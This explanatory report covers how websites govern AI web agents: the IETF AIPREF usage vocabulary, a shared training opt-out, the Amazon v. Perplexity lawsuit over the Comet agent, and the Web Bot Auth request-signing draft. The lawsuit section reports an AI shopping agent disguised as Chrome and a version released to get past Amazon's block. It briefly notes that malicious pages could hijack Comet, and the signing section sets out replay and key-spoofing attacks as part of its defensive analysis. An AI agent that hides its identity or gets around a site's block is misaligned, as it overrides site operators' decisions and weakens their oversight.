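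Neither source separately examines web agents that click and fill in forms. A study of them could adapt Cloudflare's method. The researchers would place a unique word on a disallowed page and give the agent a task that requires that word. In some runs the user would supply the page's address, and in others the agent would have to find the page through a link. The researchers would then check the logs to see whether the agent fetched robots.txt first, and its reply to see whether it told the user why it stopped, if it did. By repeating the test with several agents, they could compare each agent's behavior with what its developer promises.

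### What AIPREF would let a site express

Robots.txt governs which pages a crawler may fetch but has no rule about what happens to the text afterwards. Gary Illyes of Google, who co-wrote RFC 9309, calls it "an access preference protocol", according to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Illyes*. A site operator who wants to appear in search results but not in training data has to know the names of each company's bots and write separate groups of rules for them. This fails if one crawler collects pages for both purposes.

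The IETF set up its AI Preferences working group, known as AIPREF, to fill this gap. The group's charter, on the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page, calls for a vocabulary of preferences, a way to attach them to content and a method for reconciling conflicting ones. The current vocabulary is a draft of September 2026 by Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*. It has three categories:

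- `train-ai`: using content to change the learned parameters of a generative model;
- `ai-use`: feeding content to a generative model, unless the user provided it directly;
- `search`: using content to select pages and direct people to them, with links and short excerpts but no generated summaries.

A site can allow or disallow each category, and any category it doesn't mention counts as "unknown". If two statements conflict, the more restrictive one applies. In robots.txt, by contrast, "allow" should take precedence when it ties with "disallow". A contract between a site and a developer can override the site's general preference.

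Illyes and Thomson (2026), in *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP*, propose two places for these statements. One is a new line in robots.txt, and the other is a header that the server sends along with the page. The railway could write:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /booking/
Content-Usage: train-ai=n, ai-use=n
Content-Usage: /timetable/ train-ai=n, ai-use=y
```

Under this file, crawlers may fetch everything except the booking pages. Nobody should train a generative model on the content, but AI systems may use the timetable to answer questions. The file sets no usage preference for the booking pages, because the new line applies only to pages that a crawler may fetch. The header would reach agents that never read robots.txt, as long as their software looks for it.

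Keller and Thomson say explicitly that developers can still choose not to follow these preferences. Flanagan (2026) explains in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* that AIPREF also does not try to authenticate crawlers or check compliance. Another IETF group, Web Bot Auth, works on authentication.

### Whether the vocabulary covers web agents

The `ai-use` category probably covers part of what a web agent does. When the booking agent finds the railway's site by itself and passes the page to its model, it uses content that the traveller did not directly provide. If the traveller uploads a timetable as a file, the category does not apply. Keller and Thomson list as unresolved whether pasting the page's address into the chat counts as providing the page "directly".

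The answer matters for user-triggered requests. If a pasted address counts, a user could get around the site's robots.txt preference by typing one line, a concern that a participant raised at the April meeting. If it doesn't count, a reader who asks an AI system to translate a page would be going against the site's preference, although the same reader could copy the text into the chat without doing so.

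Even a clear answer would not give the railway a good rule for agents, because the vocabulary describes how content is used, not what a visitor does on the site. The railway can't use it to say that an agent may look up trains but not buy tickets, or may buy one ticket but not fifty. Setting `ai-use=n` would discourage the agent from reading the page, which it must do to book a ticket there. A separate list of permitted actions, such as searching, logging in and paying, would suit these cases better.

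During the April discussion of websites' terms of use, one participant argued that these terms generally govern people and logged-in users, while machine-readable preferences address crawlers on public pages. The booking agent fits neither description, because it is software working inside a customer's account. The group decided to keep access and later use strictly separate. This simplifies the drafts, but whether the agent may enter still depends on robots.txt, technical barriers and the terms.

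### Where the group disagreed

The group has disagreed from early on about the use of content when a model answers a question. Open Future's *IEFT AI preferences working group* (2025), published by the organisation of one of the vocabulary's editors, describes a meeting in July 2025 at which members largely supported the overall approach but could not agree on a category for AI use. At a meeting in Zürich in October, the group changed its method to defining what comes out of a system rather than what goes in, as Open Future's *Evolution of the AI preference vocabulary during the Zürich interim meeting* (2025) explains.

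By November 2025, a final call for consensus had failed and the group was "back to square one", according to the IETF's *Session Summary* (2025). It had already moved its deadline from August 2025 to August 2026. In March 2026, the chairs reported that the group had removed many contentious terms and was aiming for a minimal version. They also said members made progress at meetings but little in between.

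Search also caused conflict, because publishers want to refuse training without disappearing from search results, but search engines now use AI models to rank pages. The September draft therefore lets a site that permits search also permit training models used only for search. Members also disagreed about which models the training category should cover. In April, most people in the room preferred a definition covering AI models in general, but the later drafts cover only generative ones.

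The August version of the vocabulary by Keller and Thomson had categories only for training and search. The September version restored a category for AI use but carries a warning that its contents do not reflect the group's consensus. Neither draft had gone to the IETF's steering group for approval by October 2026, although the deadline had passed.

### The shared opt-out of October 2026

On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they would follow a simpler signal, proposed in an Internet-Draft by Kevin Kelley of Anthropic. He submitted the draft as an individual, and the IETF has not endorsed it. A site adds a group named `__usage_ai-training` to robots.txt and lists the pages that developers may or may not use for training. Rules in an existing asterisk group never count as training preferences, so developers do not apply old rules for search crawlers to training by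 accident.

Anthropic has begun work on the opt-out, OpenAI plans to follow within months, Microsoft will start on 1 February 2027 and Google aims for 2027, according to TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan*. Unless a site sets a separate rule for Google, Google will also apply the opt-out to "grounding" in its Gemini apps, the use of indexed pages to support an answer. A site that only wanted to stop training could disappear from those answers. Microsoft will offer a separate preference for grounding. This is closer to the dispute over user-triggered requests, but it covers answers in Microsoft's products, not agents that act on a site.

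The signal doesn't change how user-triggered requests are handled. It doesn't control which pages a bot may fetch, and OpenAI's existing robots.txt policy stays in force. The companies could also agree more easily on training, because an opt-out from training doesn't stop their products from opening a page for a customer.

Some publishers dislike how the agreement was made. Alex Springer of SPUR, a publishers' coalition, said in Digiday's *WTF is the AI training opt-out policy token?* that the companies were using their combined influence to impose an unreviewed draft that falls far short of what content owners need. His objection to the procedure is fair, but sites would gain more from four large developers following a narrow rule than they have from AIPREF's drafts so far. Kelley's draft expires on 3 May 2027 unless he renews it. He plans to propose his design as a change to the draft by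 Illyes and Thomson, which he says the group has set aside while it works on the vocabulary.

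## Amazon v. Perplexity: must an agent identify itself?

Robots.txt is voluntary, so a site operator who wants to force an agent out may have to go to court. Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet on 4 November 2025. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), a brief from outside groups, lists the case as No. 3:25-cv-09514 before Judge Maxine Chesney in federal court in the Northern District of California, and as No. 26-1444 on appeal in the Ninth Circuit. In December 2026, no order requiring Comet to identify itself was in force. The Ninth Circuit had held that US hacking law probably did not cover what Perplexity did, but it left Amazon free to regulate its customers' access by contract.

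### How the dispute began

Amazon's version of events comes from a letter its lawyer sent to Perplexity on 31 October 2025. *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025) traces the dispute to November 2024, when Perplexity's "Buy with Pro" function placed customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed, which could make returns difficult. According to the letter, Perplexity agreed to stop, and to keep AI agents out of Amazon's store until the two companies had agreed on terms.

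Comet works inside the customer's own account. Amazon noticed Comet's agent in its store in early August 2025 and complained that the agent presented itself as Google Chrome. The Conditions of Use for Amazon customers require agents to identify themselves, but Perplexity refused. Amazon then blocked the agent, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the block. Amazon's letter gave Perplexity until 3 November to comply.

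The Chrome label alone is weak evidence of deception, because many other browsers send it too. The new version is more serious because, if Perplexity built it to get past the block, as Amazon alleges, it knew that Amazon had refused its agent and chose to continue.

According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Perplexity then declined to identify the agent with a User-Agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. Identifying Comet would therefore probably have led Amazon to block it. Amazon's letter demanded that Comet identify itself and that Perplexity respect whatever Amazon then decided. Perplexity had little reason to accept the first demand without a limit on the second.

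The complaint accused Perplexity of breaking the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar California law. It compared Comet to a burglar whose trespass "involves code rather than a lockpick", as quoted in MLex's *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent browser* (2025). Perplexity called the suit a "bald attempt" to keep customers from using Comet, because AI agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

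### Whose permission counts

The CFAA, passed in 1986, is the main US law against hacking. It punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, or who exceeds the access they have, and it lets some victims sue. Amazon had to show that Perplexity accessed Amazon's computers and did so without authorisation. Most earlier disputes were about authorisation.

The closest precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. Power ran a rival social network and used Facebook members' accounts with their permission. Facebook sent Power a demand to stop and also put up technical blocks, but Power continued. The court held that Power needed permission both from the members, who controlled their data, and from Facebook, which stored it on its servers. By that reasoning, a railway could refuse a booking agent even if a traveller had given the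 agent their railway password.

Chesney applied this rule on 9 March 2026 and granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. Search Engine Journal reported that she treated the user's consent and the platform's authorisation as separate requirements. She delayed the order for a week so that Perplexity could appeal. According to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), the Ninth Circuit put the order on hold before it took effect, so Perplexity did not have to remove Comet from Amazon's store.

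The Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States* complicates the two-permission rule. A police sergeant had taken money to search a licence-plate database, which his department's policy forbade. The Court held that he had not broken the CFAA, because he was entitled to use the database and the policy restricted only what he could use it for. It described authorisation as a gate that is either up or down, meaning that a person either can or cannot enter a system or a part of it.

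The result for Comet depends on which access barrier, or "gate", a court considers. A customer's valid password opens the account, but Amazon also tried to block Comet's agent in August 2025. *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026), a lawyer's commentary in a Harvard law journal, argues that only the password gate should matter. Amazon's block targeted the software that a logged-in customer had chosen and left the customer's password valid. Wu considers the block a term of service "dressed in code" and adds that *Van Buren* left open whether limits of this kind count as gates.

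That argument is strong when a site has only a sentence in its terms, but weaker when the developer has deliberately bypassed a working barrier the site built, because such a barrier resembles the gates the Supreme Court had in mind more than the sergeant's policy did. The Ninth Circuit avoided this issue by deciding the case on the question of access.

### The Ninth Circuit's answer: the user goes in

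The appeals court based its ruling of 4 August 2026 on how Comet's agent, the Assistant, works. When a customer asks for a product, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers return instructions for the next step, and the customer's browser sends the resulting request to Amazon. On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never communicated with Amazon's.

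Amazon argued that the Assistant's actions were Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers sent it instructions for navigating the store. Perplexity compared the Assistant to ordinary browser functions, such as filling in a saved address at checkout. According to Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested at the June hearing that one could picture the user handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers, and said that much depended on finding the right analogy.

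The panel sided with Perplexity. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company, and the Assistant is neither. The court called it "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*), so the customer was the one accessing the store. The court distinguished *Power Ventures* because the judges in that case had assumed access without examining it and had focused on authorisation.

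The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. Amazon's reading might have exposed customers to criminal charges for helping the agent to enter. The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one. The court found that an injunction "would impair consumer choice", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

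McCarthy, who had called the March decision "shockingly poor", welcomes the result but stresses how narrow it is. The court wrote that it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and that other claims, such as torts, remained possible. It ruled only on whether Amazon was likely to win, and did not decide whether the customer's permission would have been enough if Perplexity had been the one accessing the site. Whether a user's consent overrides a site's refusal therefore remains open for other kinds of agent. Rijo (2026) writes in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that no statute now lets retailers bar agent traffic, but this goes further than the ruling, which considered only two statutes and one product.

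Under the ruling, a great deal depends on where a request starts. If the same model chose the same clicks but Perplexity's own computers sent them, Amazon's store would receive much the same requests, yet Perplexity might count as the one accessing the store. Wu would instead let a developer inherit the user's permission as long as its agent carried out the user's task. The developer would lose that permission by using the session for its own purposes, such as collecting data for another product.

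Wu's test is a better fit than the court's for people's reasons for using agents, but it is harder to apply because a site sees the requests and not the instruction behind them. Wu replies that a site can examine its logs and obtain the rest of the evidence during a lawsuit. That may work for Amazon, but it doesn't help a railway that has to decide within milliseconds whether to answer a request.

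### Amazon's case for a label and a veto

Amazon's best argument is about security. An agent in a logged-in account can see addresses and past orders and spend money, and researchers had shown that malicious pages could take control of Comet. If a customer's account shows unusual activity, Amazon needs to know whether software is operating it and which company to contact. Amazon takes longer to find this out when the agent is disguised, and ordinary fraud detection also becomes less reliable, because thieves use automated browsers too.

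Amazon also claims a right to decide whom it does business with. Its spokesperson Lara Hendrickson compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The comparison fits "Buy with Pro", which ordered through Perplexity's own accounts. It fits Comet less well, because the buyer is an existing Amazon customer who has chosen a different way to operate the site.

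Amazon's complaints about quality are the least convincing. Kaba writes that Comet may miss the best price and doesn't offer to add a product to an existing delivery. These may be good reasons to shop without Comet, but customers can judge that for themselves. Amazon's financial interest is also harder to separate from the customer's interest here, because its personalised pages carry advertising as well as useful suggestions.

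### Perplexity's case for the user's choice

Perplexity's strongest argument is that a customer who is allowed to shop at Amazon's store should be free to choose the software they use to do it. A legal power to exclude software could also be used against password managers and screen readers. EFF, a digital-rights group that supported Perplexity along with Mozilla and others, praised the court for recognising that users operate the Assistant.

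The American Civil Liberties Union and Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute raised a different concern, that Amazon's reading of the law would deter journalism and research in the public interest (Knight Institute, *Amazon v. Perplexity AI*, 2026). Some of that work uses automated tools on sites whose owners may not welcome scrutiny. If ignoring an owner's objection were a crime, a company could stop an investigation by sending a letter. The groups' argument does not depend on Comet being safe or well designed.

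Perplexity also told the appeals court that Amazon wanted to stifle competition so it could promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Amazon does have such a tool, "Buy for Me", which Wu describes as completing purchases on other retailers' sites for Amazon's customers. In January 2026 Amazon told the district court that its own shopping agent differed from Comet and that the comparison was a distraction (Mealey's, 2026, *Amazon, Perplexity Wage Battle Over Importance Of Agentic AI Shopping Bots*). Even if the two products differ in how openly they behave, Amazon would benefit from keeping a rival agent away from its customers.

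These arguments support an agent's right to enter a site better than they support its right to hide its identity there. Customers could still use Comet if it identified itself, provided that Amazon couldn't block it for doing so. A rule could therefore require agents to identify themselves and allow sites to refuse them only on stated grounds, such as a known security flaw or an excessive number of requests. Amazon could then no longer block agents just because they compete with it, which would remove Perplexity's main reason for hiding Comet's identity. Nobody asked the courts for such a rule, and they could hardly have based one on the CFAA.

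### Amazon turns to contract

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, calling Comet "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September 2026 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court. Constantin reports that it relied more on contract law and accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. The appeals court had ruled for Perplexity because Perplexity's servers had no direct contact with Amazon's, so evidence of such contact would remove the basis for that ruling.

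At a hearing on 20 November, Perplexity asked the judge to dismiss the new complaint. The judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). Because employees are people, a claim based on their own actions might avoid the objection on which Amazon lost in August.

The latest ruling, reported on 1 December, narrowed the suit but let Amazon continue with its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The appeals court had considered a browser running on the user's computer, and a mobile version that works differently could lead to a different result. Amazon has not proved these claims, since at this stage a judge asks only whether the alleged facts would support a case if true.

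Contract law gives Amazon a more natural way to demand identification, because its Conditions of Use require it. The Ninth Circuit said in a footnote that its ruling did not prevent Amazon from regulating access through its terms for users. An earlier case shows that this can work. LinkedIn failed to use the CFAA to stop the data company hiQ from collecting public profiles, but Ropes & Gray note that LinkedIn later won $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction based on its user agreement.

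The customer agreed to Amazon's conditions, so Amazon would have to show that Perplexity had accepted them too, or use another claim, such as unfair competition or trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's property, in this case servers). Amazon could instead act against its customers. Wu points out that the conditions allow it to close the accounts of people who use forbidden agents, but that nothing in the record suggests it has done so. Amazon has an obvious reason not to, since these customers are trying to buy from it.

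Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, warns in McCarthy's article that if every site can set binding conditions on software, users may break contracts without knowing it, since nobody reads the terms of each site they visit. An agent makes this worse because it may visit dozens of sites in one task. It could read the terms for its user, but terms written for lawyers are a poor way to tell software what it may do.

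### What a ruling leaves to standards

A court can decide whether Perplexity broke a law and order it to stop or pay. It can also work out how old rules apply to a new product, which no standards body has the authority to do. However, thirteen months after the complaint, the courts had mainly settled who "accesses" Amazon's store when someone uses Comet on a computer. A decision on the remaining claims would directly bind only the two companies. Agents visit sites worldwide, but the decision would set a precedent for courts in part of one country at most.

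Even a complete victory for Amazon would not settle the technical details of how agents should identify themselves. If Chesney ordered Comet to identify itself, Perplexity could comply by changing its User-Agent string, but the order would not specify what other developers should send or how the railway should check it. Sites and developers would still need to agree on a format for signed requests.

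The August ruling may also encourage developers to build agents that are harder to identify. Ropes & Gray advise developers that agents are less likely to raise CFAA concerns if the user's device remains the point of contact with a site. Sites find those agents the hardest to recognise. ChatGPT Agent is easier to identify, but it runs on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could not rely on the same defence with equal confidence. The court was interpreting the word "access" and did not intend this effect, but under the statute an agent gains no legal advantage by identifying itself.

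So far the case does not seem to have made disclosure normal among developers. Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in September 2026, and Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself while browsing. Amazon asked Meta to remove the store from Muse. Meta declined, and Amazon began blocking the agent on 20 September. Customers saw a notice that an "unauthorized AI agent" violated the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon also objected that Muse appeared to store customers' passwords. Meta had said at the launch that Muse could use passwords from secure storage without seeing them. Amazon evidently recognised Muse without a label, but a small shop may not have the staff or data to do the same.

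Other companies are admitting agents on agreed terms. Shopify, which provides software for online shops, has launched "Agentic Storefronts", through which agents can find products and pay. OpenAI and the payment company Stripe have built a protocol that lets merchants sell through agents while remaining the official seller. Wu presents these as signs of a move toward contracts, but doesn't claim that the lawsuit caused them. Such agreements work where the merchant wants the sale and the developer wants access, but they offer less to a customer whose preferred agent comes from a company the shop regards as a competitor.

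## Web Bot Auth: signing an agent's requests

The IETF's Web Bot Auth working group is developing a common format for signed requests, so that sites don't have to trust a label that other software can copy. The format uses HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421), an existing standard for signing parts of a request in HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to fetch pages. Web Bot Auth is still a draft. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, by Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare and Sandor Major of Google, sets out the version of 1 September 2026.

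### Why names, addresses and passwords are not enough

The User-Agent string is easy to fake. Sites also use it to decide how to display a page, so an agent built on Chromium may need to send Chromium's string even if its developer wants sites to recognise the agent.

Lists of IP addresses are harder to fake, but many developers rent their servers from cloud companies. The cloud company lists a server's address as its own and the developer lists the same address as the agent's, but sites have little evidence that the developer is the one renting the server. Buying a dedicated block of addresses is slow and expensive, and the block may have a bad reputation from earlier owners. Some sites use reverse DNS to look up the name registered for an address, but minutes published by the IETF (2025) record "operational issues" with that method too.

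A developer could also agree on a secret with each site and have the agent send it like a password. The developer would have to arrange this with every site before the agent's first visit, and contact all of them to change a leaked secret. Meunier and Major forbid signatures based on shared secrets for another reason. If the site and the developer both know the secret, either could have produced the signature, so it can't settle a dispute about who sent a request.

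### How a site checks a signed request

Suppose the booking agent's developer controls the domain `signer.example.com`. It creates a pair of keys. The private key produces signatures and stays secret, while the public key can only check them. The developer publishes the public key in a directory, a file at a fixed address on its domain:

`https://signer.example.com/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`

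Each key in the directory has an identifier calculated from the key itself. The sample key in the draft is valid for 30 days, and sites may store the sample directory for one day. To replace a key, the developer publishes the new one next to the old one and later removes the old one. The address stays the same, so sites still recognise the agent.

The agent then sends a request with three extra headers. Here is the draft's example, with the railway as the site and some items reordered:

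```
GET /search/paris HTTP/1.1
Host: railway.example
Signature-Agent: sig="https://signer.example.com"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig");
    tag="web-bot-auth"; keyid="ba3e64==";
    created=1700000000; expires=1700011111
Signature: sig=abc==
```

`Signature-Agent` gives the railway the location of the keys. `Signature-Input` lists the signed components, the key's identifier and the period of validity. `Signature` contains the signature, shortened here to a placeholder.

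The two times are in seconds since the start of 1970. The signature is valid for 11,111 seconds (1700011111 − 1700000000), or about 3 hours and 5 minutes, from 22:13:20 UTC on 14 November 2023 to 01:18:31 the next morning. Meunier and Major recommend a maximum of 24 hours.

To produce the signature, the agent's software first writes out the signed components as text:

```
"@authority": railway.example
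"signature-agent";key="sig": "https://signer.example.com"
"@signature-params": (the contents of Signature-Input)
```

`@authority` is the name of the site. The software signs this text with the private key and sends the result. The railway then goes through five steps:

1. It reads the three headers and checks the tag and the expiry time.
2. It looks in its own store for keys from the address in `Signature-Agent`. If it has none, it fetches the directory, without following redirects.
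3. It selects the key that matches `keyid`.
4. It writes out the same text from the request it received and uses the public key to test the signature against it.
5. It decides what to do with the visitor, which may mean admitting it, limiting its requests or blocking it.

Step 3 is unsafe if the railway searches its store by `keyid` alone. Suppose a scraper publishes a key at its own address, and the railway stores that key. The scraper then signs a request with the key but names the booking agent's address in `Signature-Agent`. The railway finds the scraper's key, accepts the signature and records a visit from the booking agent. The booking agent's developer can't notice this because the railway never fetches the agent's directory. Meunier and Major therefore require sites to look up the address and the key together.

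The check can also be inconclusive, for example when the directory is offline. Meunier and Major advise sites to record such a request as "unverified" rather than as forged or trusted. A failure at one developer could leave all its agents unverified at once wherever the stored keys have expired.

### Copying a signature to another page

The signed text in the example contains the railway's name but not the page. Someone who obtains the request could copy its three headers onto a request for `/booking/`, and the signature would be valid until 01:18:31. The signature wouldn't work at another company's site, because the name in the signed text wouldn't match.

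An agent can prevent most of this by signing more of the request. In the table, "method" means the type of request, such as GET to read a page or POST to submit a form.

| What the signature covers | Where a copy works until it expires |
|---|---|
| site name | any page of the site, with any method and form data |
| site name, method and path | the same page and method, with other search terms or form data |
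| full address | that exact address, with any method and form data |
| full address, method and a digest of the form data | an exact repeat of the request |

The draft requires only the first row. Meunier and Major leave the digest optional because most automated traffic reads pages, and computing a digest would force every agent to hold the data before sending it. That is a good reason for crawlers but a weaker one for agents that submit payments. A booking agent could sign few parts of the request when it searches for trains and all of them when it pays. If an agent signs the full address, a proxy between it and the site may invalidate the signature by rearranging the search terms.

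Even a signature over the whole request doesn't stop someone from sending an exact copy of it again. To prevent this, the agent can include a nonce, a value meant to be used once, and the railway must keep a record of the values it has already seen. The draft lets sites ask for a nonce but doesn't require one.

The risk depends on who can see the request. Encryption hides it from strangers on the network, but the site's proxy can read it, and it may end up in a log that others can read. A copied signature doesn't include the traveller's login cookie, so it doesn't give access to the traveller's account. More likely, a scraper would use it to enter the site under the booking agent's name, and the developer would be blamed. Short signature lifetimes limit the damage. Some of the draft's test data is valid for about 100 years so that the tests don't expire, and Meunier and Major warn developers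 not to copy those settings.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the holder of a key published at a particular address signed the covered parts of the message. A site can then recognise that key on the next visit. According to Meunier and Major, the signature doesn't show who operates the agent, "whether the Agent is benign, or whether the request is authorized".

A fraudster could register a domain that resembles OpenAI's, publish a key there and send valid signatures, so the railway must already know which address belongs to OpenAI. If a malicious page takes over an agent, the agent still signs its requests as before. A signature also doesn't settle whether the traveller and the railway have agreed to a purchase, so the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity would have continued even if Comet had signed every request.

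An operator also can't conclude anything from a missing signature, because the visitor may be a person, a scraper or an honest agent whose developer hasn't adopted the protocol. Developers can abandon an address with a bad record and start again at a new one. Meunier and Major accept this, since they designed the protocol for "honest clients that want to be recognised".

One request may involve several companies. In another of the draft's examples, a user's agent works through a remote browser run by a different company, and each adds its own signature. This could help in disputes like the one over Perplexity's disguised traffic, which Perplexity attributed to BrowserBase. If both companies had signed, the site could have seen both names. The remote browser's signature would show that it forwarded a request with the agent's signature, but not that the agent's developer had authorised the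 forwarding.

The protocol fits hosted agents better than local ones, which run on the user's own computer and are already the hardest for sites to identify. The draft assumes that the developer owns the private key. OpenAI can keep its key on the servers that run its cloud browser. If Perplexity put one key into every copy of Comet, a skilled user could extract it and use it to sign a scraper's requests. Comet could instead ask Perplexity's servers to sign each request, but this would add a delay and tell Perplexity which sites the user visits. A separate key for each user would avoid both problems but make every user recognisable.

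### From the first drafts to the working group

Meunier presented two drafts to the IETF's HTTP group in spring 2025, one on the key directory and one on signing requests. IETF's *Web Bot Auth*, the request for a founding session that summer, left out most uses by agents as "more uncertain and complex", but the group's later charter includes them. The IETF's steering group announced the working group on 23 October 2025 (IESG, *WG Action*, 2025).

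The group's first meeting, on 4 November, went badly for the drafts. Several participants wanted to know what problem the group was solving, and the chairs dropped the detailed presentations. Brian Campbell suggested that an existing method, in which both sides prove their identity when they set up the encrypted connection, would be less burdensome. David Schinazi, one of the chairs, concluded that many in the room disagreed with the charter, according to minutes from the IETF (2025).

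Meunier and Major then combined the two drafts. Their June 2026 text was meant only to inform, but in August they changed it to a draft intended to become a standard. The working group adopted it on 1 September, and that month's text became the group's first official version.

The charter in IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* lists three milestones, each of which required the group to send documents to the steering group:

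| Document | Due | Position in early September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| method for authenticating bots | 30 April 2026 | adopted as a draft on 1 September, not sent |
| way to convey more information about a bot | 30 April 2026 | no document listed |
| operational guidance, including effects on the web's openness | 31 August 2026 | no document listed |

The group therefore missed all three dates and adopted its main draft one day after the last of them. The IETF met again in San Francisco in mid-November, but no newer draft appears to have followed. As of December 2026, Web Bot Auth is a working-group draft that expires on 5 March 2027 unless the group renews it. Meunier and Major have changed the format of one header since early users adopted it, so sites may have to accept both formats for a while.

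### Who signs and who checks

OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was the only product in the Index that signed its requests. Google now signs some requests from Google-Agent, which fetches pages for users, but a site that blocked every unsigned request from Google-Agent would turn away genuine ones. Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests* reports that Google still tells sites to rely mainly on IP addresses, reverse DNS and User-Agent strings. Meta began testing Web Bot Auth in October 2026, weeks after Amazon complained that Meta's Muse agent did not identify itself.

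More companies can check signatures than produce them. Cloudflare checks them for the sites it protects. Akamai's *Redefine Trust with Web Bot Authentication* describes a similar service, which checks the signature before the request reaches the customer's server and lets the customer choose whether to admit, challenge, delay or block the agent. DataDome's *Web Bot Auth* also announces support. In *Stytch supports Web Bot Auth for agent and bot verification*, Chen (2025) names BrowserBase as a partner of Stytch, which sells login software. All of these companies sell related services, so their announcements show that sites can buy signature checking, but don't show that many sites use it.

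There seems to be no public figure for the share of agent traffic that is signed. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, attributes 57.4% of requests to machines, but that figure covers all automated traffic, signed or not. HUMAN Security's counts allow a rough guess. If ChatGPT Agent signed all its requests and no other agent signed any, the signed share would equal ChatGPT Agent's share of agent traffic, which was 7.0% in June 2026 and 19.8% in August. The true shares are probably lower, because agents that sign are easier to recognise and count. Cloudflare and Akamai could publish a real figure from their own logs.

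### Who gains power, and who is shut out

Critics worry that signatures will give more power to the companies that check them. Cloudflare already protects a large part of the web, and one of its employees co-wrote the draft. According to Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access*, Cloudflare's directory of known bots and agents has more than 800 entries and receives about 50 applications a week. If thousands of sites admit only the agents on that list, a developer needs Cloudflare's approval to reach them. Mark Nottingham, who made the case for the work at the founding session, acknowledged in November 2025 that bots would build up reputations over time, which could concentrate traffic among a few of them.

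Supporters can reply that the protocol has no central authority. A developer needs only a domain and a key, and any site can check a signature itself, for which Cloudflare publishes free software. But the charter excludes reputation from the group's work, so each network still decides for itself which signed agents to trust and admit. The document that was supposed to address the openness of the web is also among those the group hasn't produced. In the meantime, networks could publish their admission criteria, explain refusals and let developers appeal.

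Small developers may or may not benefit from signing. A key costs far less than a dedicated block of IP addresses, which is one of Meunier and Major's main arguments. But a new address has no history, so a cautious site may treat an agent that uses one like an unsigned visitor. At the November meeting, Daniel Gillmor said the overall effect might be a "fast lane for well-resourced providers". John Levine compared it to email, where providers have spent three decades refining how they judge senders by reputation and still get it wrong.

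Some bots need to stay anonymous to do their job. Gillmor's example was a bot from Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, that checks which prices a shop shows to anonymous people. If the bot has to identify itself, the shop can show it a different price or block it. Noble (2026), in *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*, a post for EFF, defends automated access more generally because journalists, researchers and watchdogs depend on it.

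The draft doesn't require agents to sign their requests, and Meunier and Major write that it gives sites no grounds to treat unsigned requests differently. But it doesn't stop sites from doing so, and signing remains voluntary only as long as sites admit unsigned visitors. Once the largest agents sign, operators under pressure from scrapers may well stop admitting unsigned visitors, because they would lose few customers.

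Alissa Cooper questioned whether sites need to know a bot's identity, or only how it behaves. An operator with overloaded servers could limit each visitor's requests without learning who the visitor is. The IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), an individual draft by Rescorla and Barnes, proposes an alternative that doesn't tie requests to a sender. The working group's July 2026 agenda gave it 40 minutes, as much time as the signature protocol (IETF, 2026). Cloudflare recommends signatures for crawlers that want to be identified, and discusses private ways to limit requests from other new kinds of client. An anonymous method would suit the Consumer Reports bot, but the railway would still want a name and a contact before letting an agent buy tickets.

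### The Signature Agent Card

The railway can follow a signature to a web address, but it can't learn from the address alone what the agent does or whom to contact. In a separate draft, Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier propose the Signature Agent Card, a machine-readable file that would supply this information. A developer could list the agent's name, its purpose, a contact, its expected request rate and the name it looks for in robots.txt. The draft also describes registries, which list the addresses where such agents publish their details. The working group hadn't adopted the draft by September 2026, although its charter calls for a document of this kind.

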